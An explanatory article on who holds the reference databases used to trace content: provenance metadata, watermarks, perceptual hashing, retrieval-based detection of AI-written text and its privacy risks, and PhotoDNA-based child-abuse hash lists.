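# Who Holds the Reference Databases Used to Trace AI-Generated Content, and Why It Matters

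## How looking content up in a database works

People can sometimes find out where a picture, recording or text came from, or whether anyone has dealt with it before, by comparing it with a stored collection called a reference database. Social media platforms, record companies, child-protection charities and AI companies use these databases. The organisation that controls a database is its holder, even if another organisation runs the servers, and anyone the holder allows to add entries is a contributor.

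Interest in these databases has grown because AI systems now produce images and audio that pass for real, and because China, South Korea, the European Union and California have passed laws requiring AI companies to mark or disclose what their systems generate. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Microsoft researchers, reviews those laws and three techniques for complying with them, one of which is looking content up in a database.

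### One image, three ways to trace it

Suppose a news editor receives a photograph of a flooded railway station and wants to know whether a camera or an AI system produced it. The editor can read the file's signed metadata, run a watermark detector on the image, or search a database for the same picture.

Metadata is information that travels with a file, such as the date and the camera model. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, but signed metadata carries a digital signature, a code that only the owner of a secret key can produce and that no longer verifies once somebody has altered the signed information. The main open standard comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under its specification, *Content Credentials*, the software that makes or edits a file writes statements about how the file came about, wraps them into a "claim", signs the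 claim, and packs everything into a unit called a manifest. The editor's software then checks that the signature is valid, that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and that the file is still the one the signer signed. This works even if nobody has kept the photograph, but somebody has to maintain the list of trusted signers.

Signed metadata can easily be lost when content is uploaded, screenshotted or converted to another file format. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and now adds a watermark to its images as well for that reason.

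A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI company places in content when its system generates it, and that a detector reads later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for images, in which an encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image and a decoder looks for those changes. By the time of the paper, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames this way, and the decoder needs no stored copy of any of them.

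A watermark needs a detector, usually with secret keys, and someone holds that detector too. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a company's own staff can read, from restricted ones, which the company lets selected parties such as journalists read, and public ones, for which anyone can obtain a decoder. Companies have a reason to limit access, because an attacker with free use of a detector can test one altered image after another and learn how to remove or forge the mark. Google gave journalists and media professionals access before it opened its detector to everyone. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, the detector also covers content from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao.

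Our editor may well find neither signal. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no result either way in that case, because someone may have removed the marks, and a photograph from an ordinary camera may never have had any.

Searching a stored collection doesn't require a watermark or other identifying data inside the file. It works on a cropped screenshot or a photograph from 1985, provided the collection already contains the picture or a code computed from it. A company that runs a watermark detector must keep the means of reading the mark but needs no copies of the images, however many there are. The holder of a reference database, by contrast, keeps a record that grows with every item and may concern identifiable people.

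Watermarking can also depend on a database lookup, because some watermarks carry only a reference number that points to a manifest in an online repository.

### Three kinds of reference database

A registry of originals contains works or recordings that their makers or owners have entered. YouTube's Content ID, a familiar example, compares uploaded videos with material from copyright owners. A match shows that a video contains material that somebody has claimed, which is good evidence of origin only if the claim is honest.

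A list of known content contains items that someone has already judged illegal or against the rules. StopNCII.org, for instance, holds codes computed from intimate images that victims have reported because others shared them, or might share them, without consent. *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, recommends that certain online services check for such images using a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The check will miss a picture that nobody has reported, however harmful it is.

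An output log contains what an AI system has generated, as full copies or as short codes. The gallery of past pictures that an image generator keeps for each user is a small example. Retrieval-based detection searches an AI system's output log for a close match to decide whether content came from that system. Only the company that ran the system can assemble a complete log. A failed search does not prove that the editor's photograph wasn't AI-generated, since another company's system could have made it. The EU's 2026 Code of Practice for AI-generated content treats logging as an optional addition to signed metadata and watermarks. IPTC, the news industry's metadata standards body, notes that logging requires a registry database.

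Image search engines such as TinEye use the same technique on pictures from the websites they have crawled. The editor can use them to find earlier appearances of the station photograph, which is often enough to expose an old picture with a new caption. However, the earliest appearance in an index may not be the original.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

Most holders compare hashes rather than whole files. A hash is a short identifier that an algorithm called a hash function computes from a file. The same function always gives the same hash for the same file. Hashes take up little space and are quick to search. They also let organisations share a list of illegal images without sharing the images.

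A cryptographic hash detects exact matches. Changing one pixel gives a completely different code, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. But the slightest alteration prevents a match, and files are constantly altered without bad intent, for example when a platform compresses an upload.

A perceptual hash, also called a fingerprint, is a short code computed from content so that items that look or sound similar get similar codes. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simplified example in which software turns a picture grey, shrinks it, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. Each square gets a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is lighter or darker than the grid's average, which produces a 25-bit code. Codes for text capture meaning instead of appearance, but they are compared on the same principle.

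Software compares two hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. In the table below, the original's hash comes from Ofcom, and the other two are invented to show how the counting works.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 01000 01110 01010 01111 11001 | 2 |
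| Unrelated picture | 10110 00011 11000 01010 10101 | 13 |

The threshold is the largest distance the system counts as a match. With a threshold of 3, the compressed copy matches and the unrelated picture does not. A higher threshold produces more false matches, which are reported matches between two items that are not the same content. If every bit of an unrelated picture's hash were set by a coin toss, the chance of its landing within 3 bits of the original would be (1 + 25 + 300 + 2,300) ÷ 2²⁵, or about 1 in 12,800. With a threshold of 5, it would be about 1 in 490. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 would therefore catch more altered copies but also produce about 26 times as many false matches.

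Hashes in real use are longer. PDQ, which Meta developed and released for anyone to use, has 256 bits. Two random hashes should differ in about 128 of them, and Meta's engineers regard a distance of 30 or less as a confident match, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), an early test of the software. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), McKeown and Buchanan tested PDQ and five other hashes on a million Flickr photographs. They altered 250,000 of the photographs in several ways and compared each altered version with its original. Their averages for PDQ, converted into bits, are as follows.

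| Change to the picture | Average bits that differ, of 256 |
|---|---|
| Heavy compression | 2 |
| Small logo added in a corner | 26 |
| 5% cropped from each side | 83 |
| Black border added | 101 |
| Mirror image | 127 |

A system with a threshold of 30 would therefore recognise nearly all compressed copies and miss most cropped ones. PDQ treats a mirrored copy as an unrelated picture. Apple's NeuralHash handled borders and crops much better in the same test, so the holder's choice of hash function matters a good deal. A poor choice can ruin a database. One simple hash that describes only a picture's colours produced three codes that were each shared by more than 20,000 different photographs.

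No single threshold is correct, so the database holder has to choose one. *PIXELMOD* (2024), a study of misleading images on Twitter, lists earlier projects that used thresholds of 6 or 8 bits for the 64-bit hash pHash, and 32 or 40 for PDQ. *Understanding the Use of Fauxtography on Social Media* (2020) matched pictures from the fact-checking site Snopes with pictures on social media, using a threshold of 6 because it gave the best balance on the study's test pairs. Even so, 11% of the reported matches were wrong, and 31% of the true matches were missed. Those error rates are acceptable for research but probably too high for a service that deletes accounts.

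Young and colleagues therefore put little weight on a perceptual match by itself. They examined 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint, and found that 20 justify high confidence. All 20 depend on a signed manifest containing an exact hash that matches the file. They would reserve fingerprint matches for forensic investigators, not the general public, and have a person compare the pictures.

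### Why the size of the database matters

A chance of error that looks negligible for one comparison can add up, because a service that screens uploads compares every new item with every entry in the list. The sum is simple:

expected false matches = items checked × entries in the list × chance of a false match per comparison

If a hypothetical service checks 1 billion uploads against a list of 2 million entries, it makes 2,000 trillion comparisons. If each comparison has a 1 in a trillion chance of giving a false match, the service should expect about 2,000 false matches. Doubling the list doubles the expected number of false matches, even if the uploads stay the same.

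Whether 2,000 false matches is a lot depends on how many true matches there are. With 100,000 true matches, about 2% of the reports are wrong, but with only 500, 80% are. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because pictures with large plain areas tend to produce similar hashes, and one bad entry can match thousands of unrelated uploads.

This sum matters when reading published error rates. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop the image-matching program PhotoDNA, told Fairbrother, in *Digital Crime Scenes*, that its signatures are distinct to about one in 50 billion. The interview doesn't make clear whether that is the chance of a false match per comparison or per uploaded image checked against the whole list. If it is per comparison, the example above yields 40,000 false matches. If it is per image, a billion uploads would most likely yield none.

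False matches are the biggest problem for output logs, because these grow with every request that users make. If Google had kept a fingerprint of each of its ten billion watermarked images and frames, screening a billion uploads against them at the same rate of 1 in a trillion would give about 10 million false matches. If our editor checked one picture against those ten billion entries, the chance of a false match would be only about 1 in 100. The lookup is therefore far better suited to investigating one suspicious item than to sorting everything that people post. Gowal and colleagues considered fingerprint search for Google's images and concluded that a company would have to delete old entries, for example by keeping only those from a fixed period. They saw more promise in combining the search with the watermark, so that an image counts as genuine Google output only if it carries the right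 mark and also matches a stored entry, and a forger would have to defeat both checks.

### Questions to ask about any holder

The matching software is the less important part of such a system. Farid called it "useless" without an organisation to supply the signatures of material that people have already identified. The remaining questions are about that organisation, and they apply equally to a film studio's registry, a charity's list and an AI company's log.

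- Who adds entries? Ofcom describes a common arrangement in which many organisations may query a shared database and only a few especially trusted ones may edit it. A careless or malicious contributor can do real damage, for example by entering a lawful picture so that every platform using the list removes it.
- Who may search? Private organisations run most hash databases. They may charge for access, set conditions, or turn away a company with which they do not want to be associated.
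- Who checks for errors? Outsiders can seldom inspect a list of hashes, least of all when the law forbids them to possess the underlying images. Reviewers face the same obstacle if the holder has kept no originals with which to compare a match. In Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse*, the regulator expects services to put more matches before a person when they use loose thresholds or unverified hashes.
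- What does the holder learn about users? If a platform sends every hash to the holder for checking, the holder can see what passes through the platform. If the holder hands out the list instead, it learns less, but an attacker has a better chance of getting hold of the list. Hashes are not anonymous either: researchers have reconstructed rough likenesses of pictures from their perceptual hashes, and a hash of personal data can itself count as personal data.
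- Who can demand access? Courts, police and regulators can ask for a record once it exists, and some governments require companies to create one. China's rules on synthetic media, for instance, oblige providers to store logs.
- What happens if the holder closes? Services that depend on a database are exposed even when it is down for a short time. A successor cannot simply convert the old entries, because there is no known way to translate hashes from one function to another. It would need the original files, and where the holder kept only hashes, or the law forbids anyone else to have the files, it would have to start the collection again.

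## A proposal for AI companies to keep a searchable log of generated text

Text loses its metadata when somebody copies and pastes it, and rewording can damage a watermark. A company that runs a chatbot can instead recognise its own output by keeping a log, since every answer passes through its computers before reaching the user. When a suspicious text turns up later, the company can search the log for a match.

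In November 2022, Scott Aaronson discussed this idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He was a computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI, and he preferred the watermark he was designing for the company's text. He said OpenAI could store everything GPT wrote in one giant database, and might have to do so for serious cases involving the police. But he doubted that the company could tell people whether GPT had written a text without also revealing how others were using GPT. He also pointed out that a match proves little when the text is very predictable, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, which GPT would give to anyone who asked.

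In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a full design and tested it. They describe their work as the first proof of concept for retrieval-based detection of text.

### Paraphrasing and the older detectors

The researchers first attacked existing detectors with DIPPER, an AI model they trained to paraphrase whole paragraphs. They trained it on different English translations of the same novels, which express the same meaning in different words. A user can set how many words DIPPER changes and how much it reorders the text.

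DetectGPT, one of the detectors tested, relies on the fact that a language model tends to assign AI-written text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of the same text. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, it caught 70.3% of passages by the language model GPT-2 XL, but only 4.6% after DIPPER had rewritten them at the heaviest setting in the test. By an automatic measure of similarity, 94% of the rewritten passages kept their meaning. A watermark held up better than the other detectors, but its detection rate still fell from 100% to 57%.

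Paraphrasing changes the wording that these detectors all depend on. Krishna and colleagues reasoned that the meaning survives, so a company that had kept the original answer could still match the paraphrase to it.

### How the lookup works

The lookup has four steps:

1. The company saves every answer that its model writes.
2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
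3. When somebody submits a suspicious text, the company computes its embedding and compares it with every stored one.
4. If the most similar entry scores above a threshold, the service reports that the company's model wrote the text.

The score is the cosine similarity between two embeddings:

score = largest value, over all entries i, of (y′ · yᵢ) ÷ (|y′| × |yᵢ|)

y′ is the embedding of the suspicious text and yᵢ is the embedding of entry i. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors makes the score depend only on their directions. If embeddings had just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

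An unaltered copy of a stored answer scores 1. A paraphrase usually scores less, so the company has to set the threshold below 1 and accept that some human texts will match by accident.

Krishna and colleagues also tried an older search method, BM25, which ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They then scored the best match by how much its wording overlapped with the suspicious text. This simpler method beat the embeddings throughout, and the paper's best-known results come from it. Even a heavy paraphrase apparently keeps enough names and unusual words for the search to find its source.

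### What the tests found

In one test, GPT-2 XL wrote long answers to questions, and the researchers searched a log of 9,000 answers from three models. The table shows the percentage of GPT-2 XL's answers that each method detected, again with 1% of human texts wrongly flagged.

| Method | Original answers | After heavy paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 74.9 | 7.6 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59.2 | 32.7 |
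| Watermark | 100 | 55.8 |
| Log search, embeddings | 100 | 75.4 |
| Log search, shared words | 100 | 95.2 |

A log of nine thousand answers is small, so the researchers built two larger ones of 15 million passages each, one written by a model trained on books and the other by a model trained on Wikipedia. They paraphrased 2,000 of the passages and looked them up. The word search found 97.3% of the paraphrases in the book log and 80.4% in the Wikipedia log.

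The search works poorly on short text. In a log of 2 million passages, it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when the query was 20 words long. Results improved with longer queries up to about 50 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A log is therefore little use for checking short product reviews or social media posts. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that paraphrasing a passage several times also makes it harder to retrieve.

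All of these results predate current AI models. The text came from GPT-2 XL, OPT-13B, GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's T5, and the rival detectors were those available in early 2023. Better prose doesn't help a text escape a log, since the search depends only on whether the company has kept something similar. But an attacker today can use a far better paraphraser than DIPPER, so the 80% and 97% figures may not hold.

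### How often a flag is right

The researchers set the false positive rate at 1% and conceded that even this is probably too high in practice. The chance that a flagged text was written by a person depends on how common AI text is among the texts checked.

Suppose a group of universities checks 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves and 1,000 that a chatbot wrote and students then paraphrased, and that the search performs as it did on the Wikipedia log. In a second case, they check the same 10,000 human essays but only 100 AI essays.

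| | 1,000 AI essays | 100 AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays flagged (1% of 10,000) | 100 | 100 |
| AI essays flagged (80.4%) | 804 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 89% | 45% |

In the second case, more than half of the accused students are innocent, although the software has not changed. Catching more of the AI essays would hardly help, because even if the search found all 100, only half of the flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help far more. It would leave 10 false flags and raise the share of correct flags back to 89%. But the company would need a stricter threshold and would then miss more paraphrases.

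The example also assumes that every AI essay came from the company whose log the universities are searching. If half of the 1,000 AI essays came from another company's chatbot, the search would flag 402 of them and miss about 600. About 80% of all flags would be correct.

A better threshold won't prevent every false flag. Language models can reproduce famous passages from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, and the log will then list Lincoln's words as the model's. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the company also search its training data and treat a text that appears in both places as memorised.

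A more ordinary problem arises when a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling. The log then contains an almost identical text, so a lookup finds a true match even though the student wrote the essay. A malicious user could exploit this by pasting in somebody else's essay and asking the chatbot to repeat it. Every user can add text to the log, and its holder can't vet them all. If the log records when each entry was made, an author who can show a draft that predates the entry has a defence.

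To catch such cases, the company would have to keep the prompts as well as the answers. Krishna and colleagues also propose using the prompts, but for a different reason. An attacker might have the chatbot write an essay a few sentences at a time, so that each stored answer is too short to match. They propose searching the prompts and answers joined together, since each new request includes the text so far. This makes the log more reliable but also much more revealing, because it contains what users typed.

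### Storage and search at full scale

Storage costs are modest. Krishna and colleagues took a 2023 estimate of 2 billion ChatGPT visits a month and assumed 500 tokens of output per visit. That makes a trillion tokens a month, or about 5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. Storing embeddings instead would take more space. One of OpenAI's embedding models produces 1,536 numbers per text, or about 12 terabytes for the same 2 billion answers at the usual four bytes per number.

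Searching 15 million entries took one second on a processor like a good laptop's, so searching a month of ChatGPT's answers would take about 130 seconds. A company could split that work among many machines.

Accuracy is harder to assess. A month of ChatGPT's output in 2023 was more than 100 times the size of the largest log in the tests. Krishna and colleagues estimated that outsiders would have to spend about $1 million to generate a billion answers for a realistic trial, so probably only an AI company could run one. They were optimistic because the detection rate on books fell by just one percentage point as the log grew from 1 million to 15 million entries. On Wikipedia text, however, it fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. The researchers kept the false positive rate at 1% throughout, so a bigger log led to more missed paraphrases. A company that kept its detection threshold fixed as its log grew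 would get more false matches instead.

Later work on other media shows how steep this trade-off can be. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for images, audio and video, tests image fingerprints at several thresholds. Loosening the threshold for one method raised the share of altered images it found from 60% to 79%, but also raised the rate of false matches from 0.4% to 16%.

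Krishna and colleagues propose searching only the period in which the text could have been written. A teacher, for example, could search only the weeks between setting an essay and collecting it. Covering two weeks instead of a year would reduce the text to search about 26-fold and remove many accidental matches.

### Why only the provider can run it

Only the company that ran a model has its outputs, so every major provider would need to keep a log, and checking an essay thoroughly would mean searching every log.

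Even that would leave a large gap. Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run the model on their own computer without its output being logged. A cheating student who knows this can avoid the search by using a local model to write the essay. Watermarks have a similar gap, since a person who runs the model can usually switch the watermark off.

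Coordination was one reason Google chose watermarking for its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that slightly biases the model's choice of words in a pattern that a detector with the right key can measure. Where the model has little choice of words, as in Aaronson's list of prime numbers, there is little room for the pattern and the detector finds nothing. A log fails on the same text in the opposite way, by producing a match for everyone who writes out the list.

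Exclusive control also gives the company power over the evidence. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a company accused of producing harmful text could use its log to prove its innocence. A survey of detection methods, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), also predicts that parties to a lawsuit may ask for access. But a company's own report that it found no match is weak evidence when the company is the defendant and nobody else can repeat the search. A court would need to order independent access, and the log would then become a source of evidence for other disputes. Copyright plaintiffs have similarly demanded OpenAI's stored chats.

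### The privacy objection

Sadasivan and colleagues warn that storing people's conversations with a chatbot could cause serious privacy problems, and Dathathri and colleagues raise the same concern. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels at work, and the company's staff, a thief or a court could read a log of the answers. Someone with permission only to search the log might also learn what other people had asked. Supporters of logging have offered several replies, but most address only one of these risks.

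Krishna and colleagues point out that OpenAI stored conversations for 30 days to monitor abuse, even for users who had turned off their chat history. A detection service that searched only those 30 days would therefore add little to what the company held. But a university investigating an essay from last term would need a much longer record, which would include many conversations that the company would otherwise have deleted.

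**Users can opt out or delete their data.** This protects honest users, but it also lets others avoid detection. A student who plans to cheat can opt out first or delete the conversation afterwards. Krishna and colleagues recognised the conflict with the GDPR, the EU law that lets people ask companies to erase their data. They argued that detection could justify a temporary refusal, on grounds such as freedom of information, legal claims or a legal duty to keep records. This argument looks weak for a log of everything, because keeping one conversation for a lawsuit is easier to justify than keeping millions in case one of them matters. The EU's 2026 Code of Practice also leaves logging optional, so it creates no duty to keep the records.

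The company can store embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and discard the text, but an attacker can often work backwards from an embedding to the text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this on commercial embedding models. The attacker in the study has stolen some embeddings and, like any customer, can compute new ones. The attack uses two AI models trained on about 8.8 million web passages and their embeddings. One model guesses the text behind a stolen embedding. The other compares the embedding of the guess with the stolen one and revises the guess, up to five times.

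With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack rebuilt 24.5% of general prompts and 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces. Part of the difference may arise because many health questions begin the same way. With an embedding model from the French company Mistral, the figures were 18.5% and 31.6%. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, which a small criminal group could manage.

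The prompts were only 60 to 80 characters long. Longer answers are probably harder to rebuild word for word, because an embedding of the same size has to represent more text. But a thief may not need every word. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that recovered the key information in texts without training a new attack for each embedding model. A company that keeps only embeddings should therefore guard them as carefully as the conversations. Its searches would also be less accurate, because the word search that did best in the 2023 tests needs the original text.

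**The company can store cryptographic hashes.** These reveal much less, since nobody can reverse the calculation. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes such a log for researchers who use AI to help write papers. It records a hash of each prompt and response, so a reviewer can later confirm that the model produced a document without the log exposing the text. This works well for somebody who wants to prove what a model wrote and has kept the exact file, but a cheating student can avoid a match by changing a comma, because any edit changes the hash.

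Krishna and colleagues recommend that the service answer only yes or no, limit the number of searches, and give access only to trusted users such as teachers. A yes-or-no answer hides the stored text but still reveals whether it exists. For example, a manager who suspects that an employee asked a chatbot to draft a complaint about a colleague could write a plausible version, with names and dates, and submit it. The manager wouldn't have to guess the exact wording, because the search is designed to tolerate paraphrase in order to catch cheats who reword generated text.

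A single yes might mean only that someone had drafted a similar complaint. An attacker could learn more by altering the draft until it scores just below the threshold, then trying one name after another to see which changes the answer to yes. Limiting searches slows this down, and requiring long queries helps because the attacker has to guess more of the text. Allowing only teachers to search excludes most strangers, but a teacher may also be curious about a particular student.

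AI companies have already leaked information of this type by accident. Many keep recent prompts in a temporary store, called a cache, so that a new prompt with the same beginning takes less time to process. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt from one account and a prompt with the same beginning from another, then measured whether the second response was unusually fast. They found that seven providers, including OpenAI for its embedding model, shared a cache among all customers. A stranger could in principle learn from the response time that somebody had recently sent a prompt with a particular opening. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

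The cache leaked, through timing, whether it held a given prompt, but it kept prompts only briefly and required an exact match at the start. A public search of an output log would openly show whether a text had a match, cover months or years of output, and work on paraphrases.

### Encrypting the log

A more ambitious answer is to build a log that even its holder cannot read. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) designed one for images in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it first.

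In this design, the AI company computes a 96-bit fingerprint of each picture, encrypts it and adds it to the database. To check a picture, a person submits an encrypted fingerprint of it, which the system compares with every stored fingerprint without decrypting any of them. Several parties, such as the AI company and a regulator, each hold a share of the decryption key and must cooperate to decrypt the result. The person then learns where the picture probably came from, but the company doesn't learn which picture they checked.

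The design protects better against theft and curious staff than storing embeddings. A thief who copies the database cannot read it without enough of the key shares. This protection matters for pictures too, because Singhi and colleagues warn that a leaked fingerprint might let someone reconstruct part of the user's prompt.

It offers less protection against the snooping manager, because a search still reveals whether a similar item exists. It also does not fully protect the log from the courts, which could order all the key holders to cooperate. Searches are slow because calculating with encrypted data takes far more computing than ordinary search, and every lookup has to cover the whole database. Adapting it to text would mean replacing the word search with short fingerprints of meaning, which would probably make it somewhat less accurate.

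Encryption also makes errors harder to catch. A university that receives a match would normally want someone to compare the two texts before accusing a student, but nobody can read the stored text in an encrypted log. Singhi and colleagues suggest also storing an encrypted copy of the full image, which the key holders could agree to decrypt when the fingerprints are very close. That would allow a proper check, but the company would again be keeping a complete copy of everything its users had made.

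## PhotoDNA and the lists of known child-abuse images

Lists of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are as closed to outsiders as an AI company's log would be, but they are probably the most widely accepted reference databases in use. Dozens of technology companies compare uploads with them and report matches, and the reports go to police around the world.

Microsoft, child-protection organisations and online platforms each control part of the system. Microsoft owns PhotoDNA, the best-known program for turning pictures into perceptual hashes and comparing them, and decides who may use it. Child-protection organisations hold the lists and decide which pictures go on them. The main list holders are the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the United Kingdom and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Each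 platform chooses whether to scan and what to do about a match.

### How PhotoDNA works

Microsoft (2009) announced PhotoDNA together with NCMEC. Microsoft Research created the program, and Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College, developed it further. Farid told SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) that it was a collaboration with Microsoft, though people often call him its inventor.

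The company has made only an outline of the method public:

1. The program turns the picture black and white and brings it to a standard size.
2. It divides the picture into squares and calculates numbers that describe the shading in each one.
3. It joins these numbers into a hash, which it can then compare with those on a list.

Outside researchers have found that a PhotoDNA hash consists of 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255, for a total of 1,152 bits, compared with 256 for Meta's PDQ. The hash describes light and shade, so PhotoDNA can't recognise a face or tell what a picture shows.

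Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to NCMEC and lets police and the makers of forensic tools use it for free. In *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013), the company described it as a freely available technology rather than a product. Users still need Microsoft's permission, and Microsoft has not published the full algorithm.

The main argument for secrecy, as with watermark detectors, is that an offender could otherwise keep testing altered pictures until one got through. A malicious person could also search for a harmless-looking picture whose hash is close to a listed one, then send it to somebody in the hope that a platform would report the recipient.

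The main argument against secrecy is that few outsiders can measure how often the program errs. Farid, one of its developers, gives a figure of one in 50 billion, which users have to take on trust. Meta published PDQ, so researchers such as McKeown and Buchanan could test how cropping and added borders affect its matching. Secrecy also gives less protection as more organisations use a program, because an attacker needs only a working copy to test altered pictures.

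A PhotoDNA hash records where a picture is light and dark, so it keeps some information about the picture. Microsoft says on its page for organisations that a hash "is not reversible" and cannot be used to recreate an image. This is true only in the narrow sense that nobody can calculate the exact original, because many different pictures can share a hash. In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a neural network on ordinary pictures and their hashes, and the network learned to produce thumbnail-quality likenesses from hashes alone. Even a blurred likeness of an abused child would harm the victim, so holders have good reason to restrict who receives their lists, whether or not Microsoft ever publishes the algorithm.

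### Who holds the lists

NCMEC is a private non-profit organisation that receives support from the US Department of Justice. It has run the CyberTipline, a national reporting service for child sexual exploitation, since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the service received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Those from companies contained 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of the reports, and just over 300 companies sent the rest. Five of those companies accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

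At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Using the list is voluntary, and most companies that made reports in 2025 do not use it.

The IWF began hashing pictures in 2015. Its list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including about 175,000 for videos, and 54 member organisations subscribed to it. During that year its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos and added 317,101 of them. It also exchanges data with the Child Abuse Image Database, which the UK government owns and British police use in investigations. IWF staff can sometimes learn a victim's identity from that database, which helps them assess pictures of older teenagers whose age is unclear from the image.

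The Canadian Centre runs national hotlines and keeps its own hash list. It also argues for wider scanning, and its primer for policymakers, *Detecting CSA online*, presents Farid's views on encryption and the technology industry's priorities.

Adding these lists together would count many pictures more than once. The IWF makes all of its PhotoDNA hashes available through NCMEC's platform, as it explains in *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. A single picture may also have several hashes, one for each hashing program that platforms use.

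Companies also use different formats for video hashes. In 2022 the Tech Coalition, an industry group, started a project with NCMEC, Meta and Google to let companies share hashes across formats. Since hashes cannot be converted from one format to another, the companies needed a partner that may lawfully keep the videos and compute new hashes from them.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse takes place. In *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List*, written from the viewpoint of a forensic software company, Barnhart explains that the total fell in 2024 partly because companies began to combine reports of the same viral picture into one. Some companies also sent fewer reports.

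### From first report to arrest

Suppose somebody uploads a picture of child abuse to a small social network, and no hotline has seen it before. Another user complains, and a moderator recognises what the picture shows. US law requires the company to report it to the CyberTipline. The report may contain the file, account details and clues to the uploader's location.

NCMEC's software first checks whether the file matches one that staff have already labelled, as files often do. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025, 48% were unique, and pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. This picture is new, so an analyst opens it and records the kind of material and the child's approximate age. NCMEC's analysts must review a picture at least three times before they add its hash to the list for companies.

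Months later, someone else posts a compressed copy on a large platform that uses the list. The platform's software computes the copy's hash, finds it close to the new entry and blocks the upload. Some companies then have an employee look at the picture to confirm the match, and others don't. Either way, the company sends its own report to NCMEC.

NCMEC tries to work out which police force should receive the report. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and 14% had no known origin. More than a tenth of the reports from companies contained too little information to show where the offence had happened. In our example the location is clear, so the local police open the file, find out who was using the internet connection, and ask a judge for permission to search that person's home.

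If the picture is still online, NCMEC can ask the company hosting it to take it down. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average.

The second platform acts on a decision that analysts made months earlier. If they listed a lawful picture by mistake, a stricter matching threshold would not help, because the picture really does match the one on the list. The only protections are careful review before a picture is listed and human review after a match.

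### How reviewers decide what goes on a list

Many organisations aim for triple verification, in which three trained people must agree that a picture is illegal. *Beyond Accuracy* (Rottier, 2025), a thesis for the Dutch regulator of online terrorist content and CSAM, investigated whether the third person makes a difference. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version of that work. The interviews with 14 experts covered five unnamed organisations that keep hash databases.

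| Holder | Reviews needed for an entry | Reviewers see earlier votes? | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three identical votes | No | 2–10 million |
| B | Each member organisation decides | Unknown | 2–10 million |
| C | Three | Yes | Under 500,000 |
| D | One or more, depending on the picture | Sometimes | 2–10 million |
| E | Two, formerly three | Yes | Over 10 million |

The IWF and the Canadian Centre both took part in the research. NCMEC did not reply to the invitation.

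Holder C has a short list because it accepts only material showing severe abuse of real children under 13. Holder D requires several reviews when a picture shows an older teenager, because errors are more likely. Holder E, which has the largest database of the five, dropped the third review after an internal evaluation found that it added little. It also wanted to reduce its staff's exposure to the material. All 14 experts mentioned the psychological strain of the work. Seven favoured two reviews in future, and seven favoured three.

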